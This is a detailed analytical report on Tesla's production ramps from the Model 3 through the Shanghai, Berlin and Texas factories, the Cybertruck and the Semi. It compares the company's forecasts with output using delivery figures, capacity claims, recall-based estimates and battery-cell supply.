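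Changing the machinery during a ramp has a further cost. Terwiesch and Xu (2004), in *The Copy-Exactly Ramp-Up Strategy*, separate learning to run a process from altering the process, and count more automation as an example of the latter. In simplified notation, their model of a factory's useful knowledge is

change in knowledge = a × learning effort − b × process change,

where a measures how easily people learn the process and b how badly a change disrupts what they have learned. They compare it to playing the piano: a pianist who moves on to a harder piece plays badly at first, however well she knew the old one. Better machinery may lower costs in the end, but part of what the workers and engineers know stops being relevant on the day it arrives.

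In this model, it can be best to delay changes to the production process, even if they cost nothing, when a company starts with little understanding of the process, demand is growing steeply, the product will be on sale only briefly, and the process is hard to improve and sensitive to small alterations. Intel, the chip maker, has followed such a policy, called "copy exactly", since about 1991. It equips its factories with the same machines it used to develop the process, even when newer ones are available, and delays modifications until output and quality are high.

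Several, but not all, of these conditions applied to the Model 3. Tesla had little experience of the process and a long queue of customers, but a car stays on sale for years, while the chips and disk drives that Terwiesch and Xu had in mind may sell for less than a year. More importantly, Intel copies a process that already works, while Tesla's module line did not work, so freezing it would have preserved the fault. The lesson for Tesla is about the period before July 2017, when it had no proven high-volume module line to copy and tried to learn how to build the car and how to automate the work at the same time.

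Chip makers have also had trouble introducing new processes. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* found that they lose some of their knowledge when they move a new process from development to the factory, and that they do better when the two sites are close together and use duplicate equipment. It also found that new processes disrupt existing ones by taking away scarce engineers for debugging. Tesla had a comparable problem with factory staff. In November 2017 it planned to build about 10 per cent fewer Model S and Model X cars in the fourth quarter than in the third, because it had moved some of the workforce to the Model 3.

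Research on car plants uses a stricter measure of success than a record week. *Pilot Production and Manufacturing Start-up in the Automotive Industry* (Almgren, 1999) studied six cases at Volvo plants in Sweden and Belgium and measured the time from the start of pilot production until a plant met its targets for both quantity and quality. *Start-up of advanced manufacturing systems* (Almgren, 1999) outlined "full-speed testing" as a way to find a system's limits early. Tesla's burst builds tested individual lines in a similar way, but running the paint shop at high speed for an hour does not test whether the lifters can keep up.

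Late or costly ramps are also common elsewhere in the car industry. *Ramp-up Process Improvement Practices for Time-to-Market Reduction* (Szabó, 2018) cites a 2007 study by Bischoff in which about 60 per cent of ramp-ups at European car-parts suppliers missed their technical or economic goals. The figure covers suppliers, not car makers, and includes projects that were on time but over budget, so it can't be used to estimate how late a new car is likely to be. It does suggest that a plan with no allowance for problems was risky from the start.

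### Too much automation, or the wrong kind?

In April 2018 Musk tweeted that excessive automation was his mistake. In its letter to shareholders that May, Tesla also admitted to "adding too much automation too quickly". But it called automation very successful in most of Model 3 production, described the switch back to manual work as temporary, and still planned to return to full automation.

Max Warburton, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein who had once researched car plants around the world, thought the plan itself was wrong. "Automation in final assembly doesn't work," he wrote in a report a month before Musk's tweet. Volkswagen and General Motors had tried it and failed, and the best Japanese producers deliberately limited it. Warburton cited a rule of lean production, the method associated with Toyota, to "stabilize the process, and only then automate," because a company that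 automates first also automates its errors.

CleanTechnica's *Highly Automated Tesla Model 3 Production Ramp Just Too Highly Automated* (2018) cites Jeffrey Liker, who wrote a book on Toyota's methods, as saying that Toyota suffered in the late 1970s from investing too much in automation too quickly. IndustryWeek's *Tesla vs. TPS* traced the dispute between lean management and computer-run factories back to at least the early 1980s. In 2016, before Tesla had built any Model 3s, MIT Technology Review's *Tesla's Next Broken Promise* expressed doubt that the company could make cars quickly and well with so little manual labour.

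By June 2018 Musk partly agreed with the critics. *Elon Musk Admits Mistakes Caused Tesla's Model 3 Production Delays* (Wieczner, 2018) reports that he told shareholders Tesla had gone badly wrong by giving robots jobs that were "super easy for a person" and very difficult for a machine. Tesla would now automate the assembly tasks that were hardest for people or most likely to injure them. This plan assigns robots only the jobs that suit them, whereas saying that Tesla automated "too quickly" implies that every job would eventually suit a robot.

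The production figures support Warburton on final assembly, where a simpler line matched GA3 on cost and quality within months. They do not support a general case against robots, since the welding and paint shops stayed highly automated and kept up with 5,000 cars a week in June. The history of final assembly also does not explain the longest delay, which was in battery modules, a product older car makers had hardly any experience of making in such numbers. Warburton and his colleague were also judging from outside, and Business Insider's *The robots are killing Tesla* quotes them acknowledging that few people had seen the line.

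Tesla may also have lost a chance to find its problems early by skipping prototype tools. Most car makers test a new model's production line with cheap prototype tools, then scrap them and install expensive permanent ones, according to *Tesla's Big Model 3 Bet Is Riding on This Risky Strategy* (Toh, 2017). Ron Harbour, a manufacturing consultant at Oliver Wyman, said that Musk was "pushing the envelope" to save time and money, according to Green Car Reports. But a source told Reuters that prototype tools had done very little for the Model X, and Inverse reported that Tesla could now modify permanent tools more easily and make them 30 per cent faster than its competitors. Prototype tools might also have missed the most important faults, because a trial run at low speed puts little strain on a module line or on hundreds of lifters.

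Munro put more of the blame on the car's design. Tesla had told shareholders that the Model 3 was designed for manufacturing and was "not difficult to build". After spending 6,600 hours taking one apart, Munro's team concluded that the body was the company's "single biggest problem". Tesla made the rear wheel well from nine pieces of metal that were riveted, sealed or welded together, while the Chevrolet Bolt, a rival electric car, had one stamped piece. Munro argued that so many welds and rivets did not suit heavy automation.

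The Model 3 may have been easy to assemble even though its body was hard to make. Tesla said the car's simple design let it build the GA4 assembly line so quickly, but that line fitted components to finished bodies, and Munro's complaint was mostly about making the bodies. His evidence also explains high costs better than it explains the delay. Body welding was among the slower lines in November 2017, but Tesla never named it as the main constraint, and Munro had not seen the factory because Tesla would not let him in. Musk conceded part of the argument on an earnings call in August 2018, when he said Tesla could join the parts of the body in a way that would make it lighter, cheaper and easier to manufacture.

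Despite its robots, Tesla had roughly 10,000 workers at Fremont, according to the Los Angeles Times. Harbour put the factory's peak workforce under Toyota and General Motors at 4,400, when it made 450,000 cars a year, or about 100 per worker. Tesla would make 35 per worker if it reached the 350,000 vehicles a year that the newspaper thought possible. Tesla did more of the work itself, such as making seats, but Munro still thought it had far too many workers. It needed so many partly because the conveyor system had failed and people had to do the work intended for machines.

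## Building known cars in new factories: Shanghai, Berlin and Texas

Tesla opened three more car factories after the Model 3's troubles at Fremont, and it began each one with a car it was already making elsewhere. Shanghai started with the Model 3 at the end of 2019, and Berlin-Brandenburg and Texas started with the Model Y in the spring of 2022. In between, Tesla introduced the Model Y at its existing Fremont plant, using mostly existing parts. Shanghai and the Model Y started earlier than Tesla had first promised. Berlin and Texas started about three months late, and then took about as long to reach 5,000 cars a week as the Model 3 had.

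| Factory and car | Promised start | Actual start | Weekly target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai, Model 3 | About August 2021 (stated August 2018); end of 2019 (stated January 2019) | Saleable cars by the end of December 2019 | 3,000 at first |
| Fremont, Model Y | Volume production by the end of 2020 (stated January 2019) | Production in January 2020, deliveries in March | Over 1,000 by mid-2020 |
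| Berlin-Brandenburg, Model Y | 2021 (stated July 2019) | First deliveries on 22 March 2022 | 5,000 by the end of 2022 |
| Texas, Model Y | 2021 (stated October 2020) | First deliveries on 7 April 2022 | 5,000 |

### Shanghai's early start

Tesla announced the Shanghai factory in July 2018, within weeks of first building 5,000 Model 3s in a single week. On 1 August it told shareholders that the plant would produce its first cars in about three years and start with a capacity of roughly 250,000 a year. This schedule was relaxed compared with Tesla's targets for Fremont.

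In January 2019 Tesla started construction in Shanghai, brought the planned start of production forward by more than a year and made the first phase smaller. It planned to have the stamping, body, paint and assembly shops running by the end of the year, and to build 3,000 Model 3s a week at first, or 150,000 a year (Tesla, 2019). It thought the faster schedule was possible because the layout and processes would be radically simpler than Fremont's. In April it hoped for volume production early in the fourth quarter.

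The Shanghai factory was ready about ten months after construction began. By October 2019 Tesla was making complete cars there on a trial basis, but it still had to finalise its manufacturing licence before it could ramp up production. It began deliveries by the end of December. The first saleable cars came at most seventeen months after the August 2018 letter, less than half the time Tesla had allowed. Tesla met the deadline for starting production that it had set in January 2019, but did not reach volume production as early as it had hoped in April.

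### "Run-rate capability" and cars built

Three figures for Shanghai's production at the end of 2019 differ widely. Tesla (2020) reported a "run-rate capability" of more than 3,000 cars a week, excluding battery packs. CGTN's *Tesla to build 4,000 Model 3s per week in Shanghai by mid-2020* (2020) put output at 280 cars a day, or 1,960 in a seven-day week. Tesla counted just under 1,000 saleable cars built there in total. The factory would have built that many in less than two and a half days at 3,000 a week, or in less than four days at 280 a day. It had therefore not kept up either pace for a working week, unless many of its cars were trial builds that Tesla could not sell.

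Like the 7,000 a week that Tesla had extrapolated for Fremont a year earlier, the capability figure measured what the machinery could produce, not how many cars were finished. Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2023) lists equipment uptime, component supply, stoppages for upgrades and regulatory considerations among the factors that determine a plant's actual rate, and a short demonstration hardly tests any of them.

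Battery packs were a large exception, because battery problems had held up the Model 3 for so long. Shanghai started making its own packs only in late December, so its first cars presumably used packs from Nevada.

Other people also turned capacity figures into output forecasts when they repeated them. Qian (2019), in *Tesla's Shanghai Plant to Be Making 12,500 Cars a Month*, based the monthly figure in the headline on a planned capacity of 150,000 cars a year. Qian also gave the plant's full capacity as 500,000 a year by June 2020, although Tesla's target of 500,000 was for all its factories. Hudson Labs (2026), which scored 151 of Musk's public predictions about Tesla, marks as correct his July 2019 forecast that Shanghai would be producing Model 3s in volume by the end of the year, citing the 3,000-a-week capability. The forecast was wrong if judged by cars built, because fewer than 1,000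 cars is not volume production for a plant of that size.

Tesla's company-wide quarterly totals can show only when an average of 3,000 cars a week in Shanghai became plausible. Shanghai almost certainly averaged less than that in the first quarter of 2020, when Tesla built 87,282 Model 3s and Model Ys. At 3,000 a week, Shanghai would have built 39,000 of them over the 13 weeks. Fremont would then have built only about 3,700 a week, little more than half its rate in the previous quarter, even though the plant ran normally until March. The Chinese government had also ordered a brief shutdown of the Shanghai plant, as Teslarati noted.

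By the third quarter, Tesla's output was consistent with Shanghai averaging 3,000 cars a week. Tesla built 128,044 Model 3 and Model Y cars that quarter. Subtracting 39,000 for Shanghai leaves about 6,850 a week for Fremont, slightly more than its best quarterly average for the Model 3 alone. But if Fremont had run at 8,000 a week, the capacity Tesla listed in July, Shanghai would have averaged less than 2,000.

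The clearest confirmation came in October 2020, about ten months after the capability claim, when Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2020) described the Model 3 in Shanghai as "achieving its designed production rate". The phrase gives no number, and Tesla had raised Shanghai's listed capacity from 150,000 cars a year in January 2020 to 200,000 in April and 250,000 in October. If the phrase referred to the October figure, Shanghai was making about 5,000 Model 3s a week and had reached its originally planned size ten months before Tesla had once expected to build the first car there.

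In its *Q1 2020 Update* (2020), Tesla also said it expected Shanghai to reach about 4,000 cars a week by mid-2020 because progress had been better than planned. CGTN reported this as "more than 4,000". In July Tesla wrote only that the rate was still rising, so it is impossible to tell whether Shanghai met the target.

### The Model Y at Fremont

The Model Y is the clearest case of Tesla starting a new car ahead of schedule. In January 2019, Tesla planned volume production by the end of 2020, probably in Nevada. By July it expected to launch the car by the autumn of 2020, and in October it moved the launch up to the summer. Green Car Reports inferred from the October date that production might begin in early 2020. According to Tesla (2020), production began that January and deliveries in March.

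Tesla had designed the Model Y to share about 75 per cent of its components with the Model 3, so many of its suppliers were already making the right parts in large numbers. Tesla used some of the Model 3's production capacity, and it installed the new equipment faster than planned by applying what it had learned at Shanghai. It also reduced the rear underbody from 70 pieces of metal in the Model 3 to two in the Model Y, and intended to reduce it to one. Munro had criticised the Model 3 for this kind of complexity.

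In the Model Y's first quarter of production, Tesla built more than 2,685 of them, the number of Model 3s it had built in the second half of 2017. That is a low threshold, but production improved in the following months. Tesla's *Q2 2020 Update* (2020) reported that the Model Y line had reached its installed capacity by the end of June, although closures had limited it to about four months of operation. The update also reported that the Model 3 had taken more than nine months to reach the same weekly rate.

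This comparison helps to settle whether Tesla met Musk's October 2019 forecast that it would be building more than 1,000 Model Ys a week by mid-2020. Hudson Labs could not check the forecast because Tesla reported the car's output together with the Model 3's. The Model 3 had been in production for nine months in early April 2018, when Tesla built 2,020 in seven days, so a rate that took the Model 3 longer than nine months to reach was probably 2,000 a week or more. Tesla very likely exceeded Musk's forecast by a wide margin, even though Fremont was closed for nearly half of the second quarter of 2020.

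### Berlin and Texas reach 5,000 a week

In July 2019 Musk said that Tesla would probably have a European factory operating in 2021. Tesla announced a site near Berlin that November and chose Austin, Texas, for its next American plant in July 2020. In October 2020 it expected both factories to deliver cars in 2021. Hudson Labs dates the first deliveries to 22 March 2022 at Berlin and 7 April 2022 in Texas, about 12 and 14 weeks after the end of 2021. Musk had made the Berlin forecast more than two years ahead, and the error was small by the standards of the Model 3. Tesla had set the Texas target only 14 months before the deadline.

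According to Electrek, Tesla generally aims for 5,000 vehicles a week when it brings a new vehicle to volume production at a new factory. It originally hoped to reach that rate at Berlin by the end of 2022. McDee (2023), in *Giga Texas joins Giga Berlin with 5,000 Model Ys made weekly*, wrote that a Tesla factory apparently becomes profitable at that rate.

| Cars in one week | Berlin-Brandenburg | Texas |
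|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | September 2022 | Not yet reached in mid-October 2022 |
| 3,000 | 18 December 2022 | Late December 2022 |
| 4,000 | Late February 2023 | About 1 April 2023 |
| 5,000 | Late March 2023 | Early May 2023 |

Teslarati reported that Berlin built more than 2,000 cars a week towards the end of September, and Drive Tesla Canada's *Giga Berlin production ramp hits 4,000 Model Ys in one week* (2023) gives the December date. TradeTheNews' *Reports Q4 $1.19 v $1.09e, Rev $24.3B v $23.8Be* (2023) summarised Tesla's update for the end of 2022, when both plants were building more than 3,000 cars a week. CBT News (2023) reported Texas's 4,000 a week from a company tweet, and evinfo.info's *Tesla Q1 Numbers* quotes Tesla on Berlin's first week above 5,000.

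All of these figures are rates over short periods. The least well supported is Musk's figure for Texas, from the earnings call of October 2022. In StatementDog's transcript of the call, *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2022 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2022), he says that Berlin had made 2,000 cars in a week and that Texas would do so "very soon", because its output the previous day, extrapolated to a week, would be 2,000. That requires only about 286 cars in one day.

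Berlin was making 3,000 cars a week at the end of 2022, 60 per cent of its target of 5,000, which it reached about three months late. Texas reached 5,000 about six weeks after Berlin. In October 2022, Tesla told investors that a "slower-than-expected" ramp at the new factories was raising its costs, according to Fortune (2022).

### Permits, parts, cells and shifts

Berlin needed final approval from the state of Brandenburg, which granted it in early March 2022, less than three weeks before the first deliveries. Electrek dates the start of production there to late 2021, so Tesla may have been able to build cars before it was allowed to sell them. The wait for approval is a good explanation for the missed start in 2021, but it cannot explain the missed weekly target nine months later, and it does not apply to Texas, which started at almost the same time.

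Parts shortages affected both plants. Electrek called Berlin's target ambitious because of the global supply-chain crisis. But by the third quarter of 2022, Tesla was reporting that the availability of components "posed less of an issue", according to S&P Global (2022). Berlin had only just reached 2,000 cars a week by then. Shortages probably slowed production more in the first months than in later ones, although Tesla's statement covered the whole company, and one factory could still have been short of parts.

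Tesla's main logistical complaint that autumn was a lack of transport for finished cars, which affects deliveries, not production. The pandemic is also a weak explanation for the new plants' weekly rates in late 2022, because TradeTheNews reports that Tesla said its production problems were largely in China.

newmobility.news' *Tesla posts new record quarter and beats forecasts* (2023) explains that Texas had to introduce Tesla's new 4680 battery cells and a pack that forms part of the car's structure, while Berlin avoided this difficulty by using the older 2170 cells. But in December 2022 Tesla's best week of 4680 production was enough for only about 1,000 cars, and Texas was building more than 3,000 a week, so at least two thirds of its cars must have used other cells. This may be why Texas took only about a month longer than Berlin to get from its first deliveries to 5,000 cars a week.

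Working hours mattered too. Berlin added a third shift in January 2023, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Giga Berlin Production Rate Reached 4,000 Model Y Per Week*, so the plant could run around the clock. Going from two equal shifts to three adds 50 per cent to a factory's hours, so a plant that makes 3,000 cars a week could make up to 4,500 at the same line speed. Berlin went from 3,000 to 4,000 in a little over two months. Much of the gap between its output at the end of 2022 and its December target of 5,000 a week may therefore have come from a shortage of trained workers for a third shift, or a decision to wait before adding one, rather than from faulty machinery.

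### How much experience helped

Tesla had good reasons to expect its new factories to ramp up faster than Fremont had with the Model 3. Its published plans show two separate general assembly lines at Fremont, because it added the tent in 2018, and a single sequence from stamping to general assembly at Shanghai. Tesla described the Model 3 as the first step in a platform it could quickly repeat elsewhere. Shanghai also made only one version of the car in its first full quarter, whereas new versions had slowed Fremont a year earlier. Tesla estimated that Shanghai cost about 65 per cent less to build per unit of capacity than the Model 3's production system in the United States.

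Local support also helped. Tesla expected to fund the Shanghai factory almost entirely with local debt, and by the end of March 2019 it had a credit line of about $522 million from local banks. Tesla had $2.2 billion in cash, and the local borrowing meant it did not have to choose between Shanghai and the Model Y. The authorities approved production within weeks of the trial cars.

Berlin is a useful test of these explanations because it had most of the same advantages. By 2022 Tesla had been building the Model Y for two years, knew its suppliers and was using a proven battery cell. The comparison below measures time from the first deliveries of each car at each plant, and uses each plant's best reported week.

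| Car and factory | Best week after about nine months | Time to 5,000 in a week |
|---|---|---|
| Model 3, Fremont | 2,020 | 11 months |
| Model Y, Berlin-Brandenburg | 3,000 | 12 months |
| Model Y, Texas | Over 3,000 | 13 months |

After nine months, weekly output at Berlin and Texas was about 50 per cent higher than the Model 3's had been at the same stage. They then lost the lead, because Fremont more than doubled its best weekly output between early April and the end of June 2018 by clearing two severe bottlenecks and adding an assembly line. Berlin's weekly output rose by about 1,000 cars every two or three months from September to February. Experience seems to have helped the new plants avoid the long initial stall, but it did not get them to 5,000 cars a week any sooner.

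The new factories also differed from the earlier ones. While Berlin was under construction, Tesla wrote that it was making "more ambitious architectural changes" to its cars and factories, and that it would change the design again based on earlier plants. In Terwiesch and Xu's model, each such change makes some of the workers' and engineers' knowledge obsolete. Tesla was accepting a slower ramp in exchange for a cheaper car, whether or not it had allowed for this in its target dates. It was also starting two factories at once, which presumably divided its experienced engineers between them.

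The closest comparison is between the Model Y projects in Shanghai and Berlin. In April 2020 Tesla promised first deliveries from both in 2021. It had already started building the Shanghai extension by January 2020, and InsideEVs (2023) dates production there to December 2020, slightly ahead of schedule. Tesla was about to break ground in Berlin in April 2020 and delivered the first cars almost two years later, so the project took about twice as long as the one in Shanghai. The authorities' speed was not the only difference, because Shanghai also had a trained workforce and a working factory next door. But Tesla's knowledge of how to build the car cannot explain the gap, since it was the same for both projects.

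## Building new vehicles: the Cybertruck and the Semi

The Cybertruck and the Semi had new designs and required new production methods, and both ran years late. Tesla delivered the first Cybertrucks almost two years after the date Musk had given for the start of production. By autumn 2026, it was building them at no more than about a ninth of the rate he had predicted. Volume production of the Semi began in September 2026, nearly seven years late.

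### The Cybertruck's late start

When Musk unveiled the Cybertruck in November 2019, he said production would start in late 2021. According to Hudson Labs, Tesla made the first customer deliveries on 30 November 2023, four years after the unveiling and about two years after production was due to start. The delay to production itself was slightly shorter, because Tesla must have built those first trucks before delivering them.

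Popular Science's *Elon Musk says ‘we dug our own grave with Cybertruck’* reported that supply problems during the pandemic made the delays worse. Those problems probably contributed, but they can't account for most of a two-year delay. Hudson Labs lists earnings calls from October 2020 and January 2021 among its sources for the late-2021 date, so Tesla was apparently still keeping to that date well into the pandemic. The Berlin and Texas factories faced the same shortages but started only about three months late.

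The truck itself is a better explanation. Fortune (2023) pointed to its radical design and stainless steel outer panels. Musk told investors in October 2023 that a vehicle this different would have "problems proportionate to how many new things you're trying to solve at scale" (quoted by Morningstar). Each new part also adds to the risk of delay, because the vehicle can't be built until every part is ready.

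### A quarter of a million trucks a year

Musk gave his volume goal on the same call, about six weeks before the first deliveries. According to Morningstar, he thought Tesla would "end up with roughly a quarter-million Cybertrucks a year". He did not expect to reach that rate in 2024. His best guess was that Tesla would "probably reach it sometime in 2025". Electrek converted the goal to 5,000 trucks a week.

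News reports gave the Cybertruck production goal an earlier deadline than Musk's quoted words support. Fortune put it at around the middle of 2025, and Electrek at about 18 months after the call, or April 2025. But the "year to 18 months" that InsideEVs (2023) quoted was Musk's estimate of how long the truck would take to contribute significantly to Tesla's cash flow. The end of 2025 is the fairer deadline for the production rate.

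The goal was also to reach an annual rate of 250,000 trucks during 2025, not to build that many that year. Fortune (2023) noted in November that 2025 output would probably be well below 250,000 even if the factory reached that rate halfway through the year. For example, if weekly output had climbed evenly from 2,500 in January to 5,000 in December, Tesla would have built about 187,500 trucks in 50 working weeks.

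Tesla's own capacity figures were much lower than Musk's goal of 250,000 Cybertrucks a year. Morningstar reported that in October 2023, before Tesla had delivered any, the company already listed capacity for more than 125,000 a year, or about 2,500 a week. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) gives the same figure. Actual capacity could have been somewhat higher than 125,000, but Tesla probably never installed the equipment to build 250,000.

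The only published upper limit on Cybertruck output is Tesla's total for "Other models", which also included the Model S and Model X until their production ended in April 2026. That total later fell well below its late-2024 level of about 1,750 vehicles a week.

| Quarter | "Other models" built | Built per week | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 13,409 | 1,031 | 10,394 |
| Q3 2025 | 11,624 | 894 | 15,933 |
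| Q4 2025 | 11,706 | 900 | 11,642 |
| Q1 2026 | 13,775 | 1,060 | 16,130 |
| Q2 2026 | 8,822 | 679 | 12,364 |
| Q3 2026 | 7,004 | 539 | 8,295 |

Even if every vehicle counted under "Other models" in the last quarter of 2025 had been a Cybertruck, Tesla would have averaged only 18 per cent of 5,000 a week. Tesla could in theory have built 5,000 in a single week of that quarter, but that would have been twice the line's listed capacity. Over the 18 months in the table, Tesla built 66,340 "Other models", about a quarter of the number of Cybertrucks Musk had expected it to build every year.

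The third quarter of 2026 gives the clearest figures for the Cybertruck, because Tesla had stopped making the Model S and Model X. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's Cybertruck sales still unimpressive despite cheaper model*, estimated that Tesla delivered 7,000 to 8,000 Cybertrucks that quarter, or about 30,000 a year. Lambert includes the Semi and the Cybercab, Tesla's driverless taxi, in "Other models". But Tesla (2026) states that its figures for the quarter cover passenger vehicles sold to customers, which may exclude the Semi. In either case, Tesla built at most 7,004 Cybertrucks that quarter, an annual rate of about 28,000.

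### Estimating output from recalls

When a company reports the output of several models as one figure, safety recalls can give a more precise estimate of a single model's output. In the United States, a car maker that finds a safety defect must tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration how many vehicles the recall covers and when it built them. If the defect affects every vehicle of one model since production began, the number recalled is close to the model's total output up to the last build date.

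A production rate can be calculated from two recalls that each cover every truck built up to a certain date. Suppose a company recalls all 12,000 trucks it built up to the end of June, and later recalls all 32,800 it built up to the end of December. It made 20,800 trucks in the 26 weeks between those dates, an average of 800 a week. The calculation has to use the build dates, because the company may file a notice weeks after it built the last affected truck.

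A recall that covers only some trucks gives a lower limit on production. If a company recalls 9,000 trucks for a faulty wiper motor from one supplier, it has built at least 9,000 trucks, and possibly many more with a different motor. Production figures that group several models together give an upper limit. If the same company made 39,000 vehicles of three models between June and December, it could have built up to 1,500 trucks a week, and the two full recalls narrow that to 800.

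Such estimates can still be wrong. A company may leave out vehicles that it exported or that it repaired before sale. Small errors in the two totals also matter more when the dates are close together, since the rate depends on the difference between the totals.

Registrations are official records of the vehicles that owners put on the road, so they trail production by the weeks a vehicle spends in transit or waiting for a buyer. If Tesla built 800 trucks a week and owners registered 600, the number of unregistered trucks would grow by 5,200 in 26 weeks. Some of those might be abroad or in showrooms, but a surplus that keeps growing suggests that Tesla is short of buyers.

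### Too few buyers

Musk forecast that the Cybertruck's production ramp would take one to two years, which is reasonable for a vehicle with so many new parts. According to Electrek, he also said it would take "immense work" to reach volume production and make money "at a price that people can afford".

The Cybertruck that Tesla sold cost more and had a shorter range than the one Musk unveiled in 2019, so people who had wanted the original did not necessarily want this one. Musk had announced a starting price of $39,900 and a range of more than 500 miles for the most powerful version. According to Hudson Labs, the cheapest version at the 2023 launch cost $60,990, about 53 per cent more, and the production versions had ranges of about 320 to 340 miles.

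By mid-2025 Tesla had a large stock of unsold "Other models" because it had been building them faster than it could sell them. From July 2025 to September 2026 it delivered 64,364 of them but built only 52,931, so at least 11,433 must already have existed at the end of June 2025. That is more than Tesla had delivered in the previous three months. By Tesla's method of calculating inventory, it is at least 82 days of supply, compared with 24 days for all its vehicles. Some of the stock would have been Model S and Model X cars, so these figures do not give the exact number of unsold Cybertrucks.

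Sales in the third quarter of 2025 support the same conclusion. Tesla's total deliveries reached a record as buyers in the United States hurried to use a federal tax credit before it expired on 30 September, but deliveries of "Other models" were 30 per cent lower than a year earlier, according to InsideEVs (2025). A year later they had fallen by another 48 per cent. Lambert attributes most of the corresponding fall in production to the end of the Model S and Model X, but Cybertruck sales were still weak even though Tesla had introduced a cheaper version.

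A shortage of batteries might also explain low output in 2026. In its second-quarter update, Tesla said the supply of battery packs was the main near-term limit on building more vehicles. 苏 (2026) reported in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* that Tesla's backlog of passenger-car orders was at a four-year high in the third quarter. These statements concern the whole company, however, and most of its cars are Model 3s and Model Ys. Tesla could have chosen to use its packs for those cars, but it would have had less reason to if many people had been waiting to pay more for a Cybertruck.

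### The 4680 cell

Battery cells were a more serious obstacle earlier. The Cybertruck uses the 4680, a cylindrical cell that Tesla makes itself and has also used in some Model Ys. The cell is named for its size, 46 mm across and 80 mm long. The older 2170 cell is 21 mm across and 70 mm long, so a 4680 has about five and a half times the volume, and a pack needs far fewer of them.

Tesla also changed the inside of the cell. Conventional cells have tabs, small metal strips that carry current out of the rolled-up electrodes. In the 4680, current leaves along the whole edge of the electrode, which shortens its path and reduces heating. Tesla planned to coat the electrodes with dry powder instead of wet paste, so that factories wouldn't need long ovens to dry them. Each change could make batteries cheaper, but Tesla had to get all of them working in the same product.

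In January 2021 Musk expected Tesla to make 100 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of its own cells in 2022, according to Hudson Labs. By July he aimed only to reach an annualised rate of roughly 100 GWh at some point in 2022. As with the early Model 3 targets, the change from a total to a rate made the goal easier.

Tesla fell far short of its target of 100 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of battery cells a year. In December 2022 it reported making 868,000 cells in one week, enough for about 1,000 cars. If each car needed 80 kilowatt-hours, that rate was equal to about 4 GWh a year, or 4 per cent of the target.

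The shortage limited the Cybertruck more than the Model Y. The Texas factory could use other cells in most of its Model Ys, so it kept increasing output. The Cybertruck needed 4680 cells, and more of them per vehicle. Assuming 120 kWh per truck, the cells from that December week would have been enough for only about 670 trucks, or about 13 per cent of the 5,000 a week that Musk later predicted.

Two years later, Tesla was making enough cells for more than 2,500 Cybertrucks a week but was building fewer than 1,750. Cells were therefore probably no longer the bottleneck, unless Tesla was using many of them in Model Ys. The cell supply would still have limited Cybertruck production to about half of Musk's goal. By mid-2026 Tesla listed capacity for more than 40 GWh of 4680 cells a year. A quarter of that capacity would have supplied about 83,000 Cybertrucks a year, again assuming 120 kWh per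 truck. That is nearly three times as many as Tesla was building.

### The Semi

Tesla unveiled the Semi in 2017 and promised production in 2019 (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla Semi finally enters volume production, 7 years behind schedule*). PepsiCo received the first hand-built lorries in late 2022. Tesla says it then spent four years redesigning the Semi "for true volume", so it evidently started deliveries with a design it did not intend to build in large numbers.

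The length of the delay depends on what counts as production. The hand-built lorries were about three years late. The first Semi came off the new high-volume line in April 2026, more than six years after the end of 2019, but this did not mean the factory was ready. In its second-quarter update, Tesla still described the Semi line as "Commissioning" and listed no capacity for it. The company announced the start of volume production on 24 September.

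The new factory stands next to Tesla's battery plant in Nevada. It builds all versions of the Semi on one line and also makes many of the parts, including batteries, axles and seats. Lambert reports that Tesla puts the factory's capacity at 50,000 lorries a year. TechSpot's *Tesla Semi enters volume production after years of delays* (2026) adds that the plant can "eventually" build that many, or about 1,000 a week.

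Tesla had reportedly begun production on the high-volume line by October, but the number of Semis remained unknown. Carscoops' *Tesla Starts New Semi Deliveries, But Won't Say How Many* (2026) reported that the company would not disclose how many it was delivering.

A heavy lorry needs a much larger battery than a car, so Tesla could make several cars with the cells that went into one Semi. That gave Tesla a reason to delay the Semi while it could sell all the cars it made. A shortage of 4680 cells did not directly cause the long delay, because the earlier Semis used 2170 cells.

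The redesigned Semi uses 4680 cells, and Tesla was increasing production of them in 2026 for the Semi, the Cybercab and the Model Y. Tesla did not give the new battery's size at the launch. If the average Semi needed 600 kWh, building 50,000 a year would take 30 GWh of cells, three quarters of the 40 GWh capacity that Tesla listed. Cell supply could limit production again if Tesla succeeds in increasing Semi output. Tesla had not yet built enough Semis to show whether haulage companies would want 50,000 a year.

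### New vehicles and repeat builds

Tesla's record suggests it predicts the start of production much better for cars it already knows how to build. Production of such cars at Fremont, Shanghai, Berlin and Texas started either early or about three months late, while the Cybertruck was about two years late and volume production of the Semi nearly seven. The original Model 3 is an exception. Although it was a new car, Tesla began building it on time in 2017 and fell behind only afterward.

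This comparison uses three new vehicles and four repeat builds. If novelty made no difference and the delays fell at random, there would be a one in seven chance that the two longest both belonged to new vehicles. The cases are also not independent. Berlin and Texas started within weeks of each other under the same management, and Tesla may have delayed the Cybertruck and the Semi partly to keep its engineers and cells for the Model Y. If so, some of the new vehicles' delay would have come from speeding up the repeat builds.

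## Annual targets, the 50% growth goal and the fall of 2024

From 2019, Tesla's main public forecast was the number of cars it would deliver in a year, and it quoted weekly rates mostly for new factories. The annual forecasts were much more accurate. Tesla met its forecasts for 2019, 2021 and 2023, missed the 2020 forecast by 450 cars, and clearly missed the 2022 forecast. It expected slight growth in 2024, but deliveries fell for the first time since the Model S went on sale.

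| Date of statement | Target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | 500,000 built in 2018 | 254,530 |
| May 2016 (Musk) | "Closer to a million" in 2020 | 509,737 built |
| January 2019 | 360,000 to 400,000 delivered in 2019 | About 367,500 |
| January 2020 | "Comfortably" over 500,000 delivered in 2020 | 499,550 |
| January 2021 | Deliveries up more than 50% in 2021 | Up 87%, to 936,222 |
| January 2022 (Musk) | Deliveries "comfortably" up more than 50% in 2022 | Up 40%, to 1,313,851; production up 47% |
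| January 2023 | Around 1.8 million cars in 2023 | 1,808,581 delivered; 1,845,985 built |
| January 2024 | Growth in 2024 possibly "notably lower" than in 2023 | Deliveries down 1.1%, to 1,789,226 |
| October 2024 | Slight growth in deliveries in 2024 | The same fall of 1.1% |

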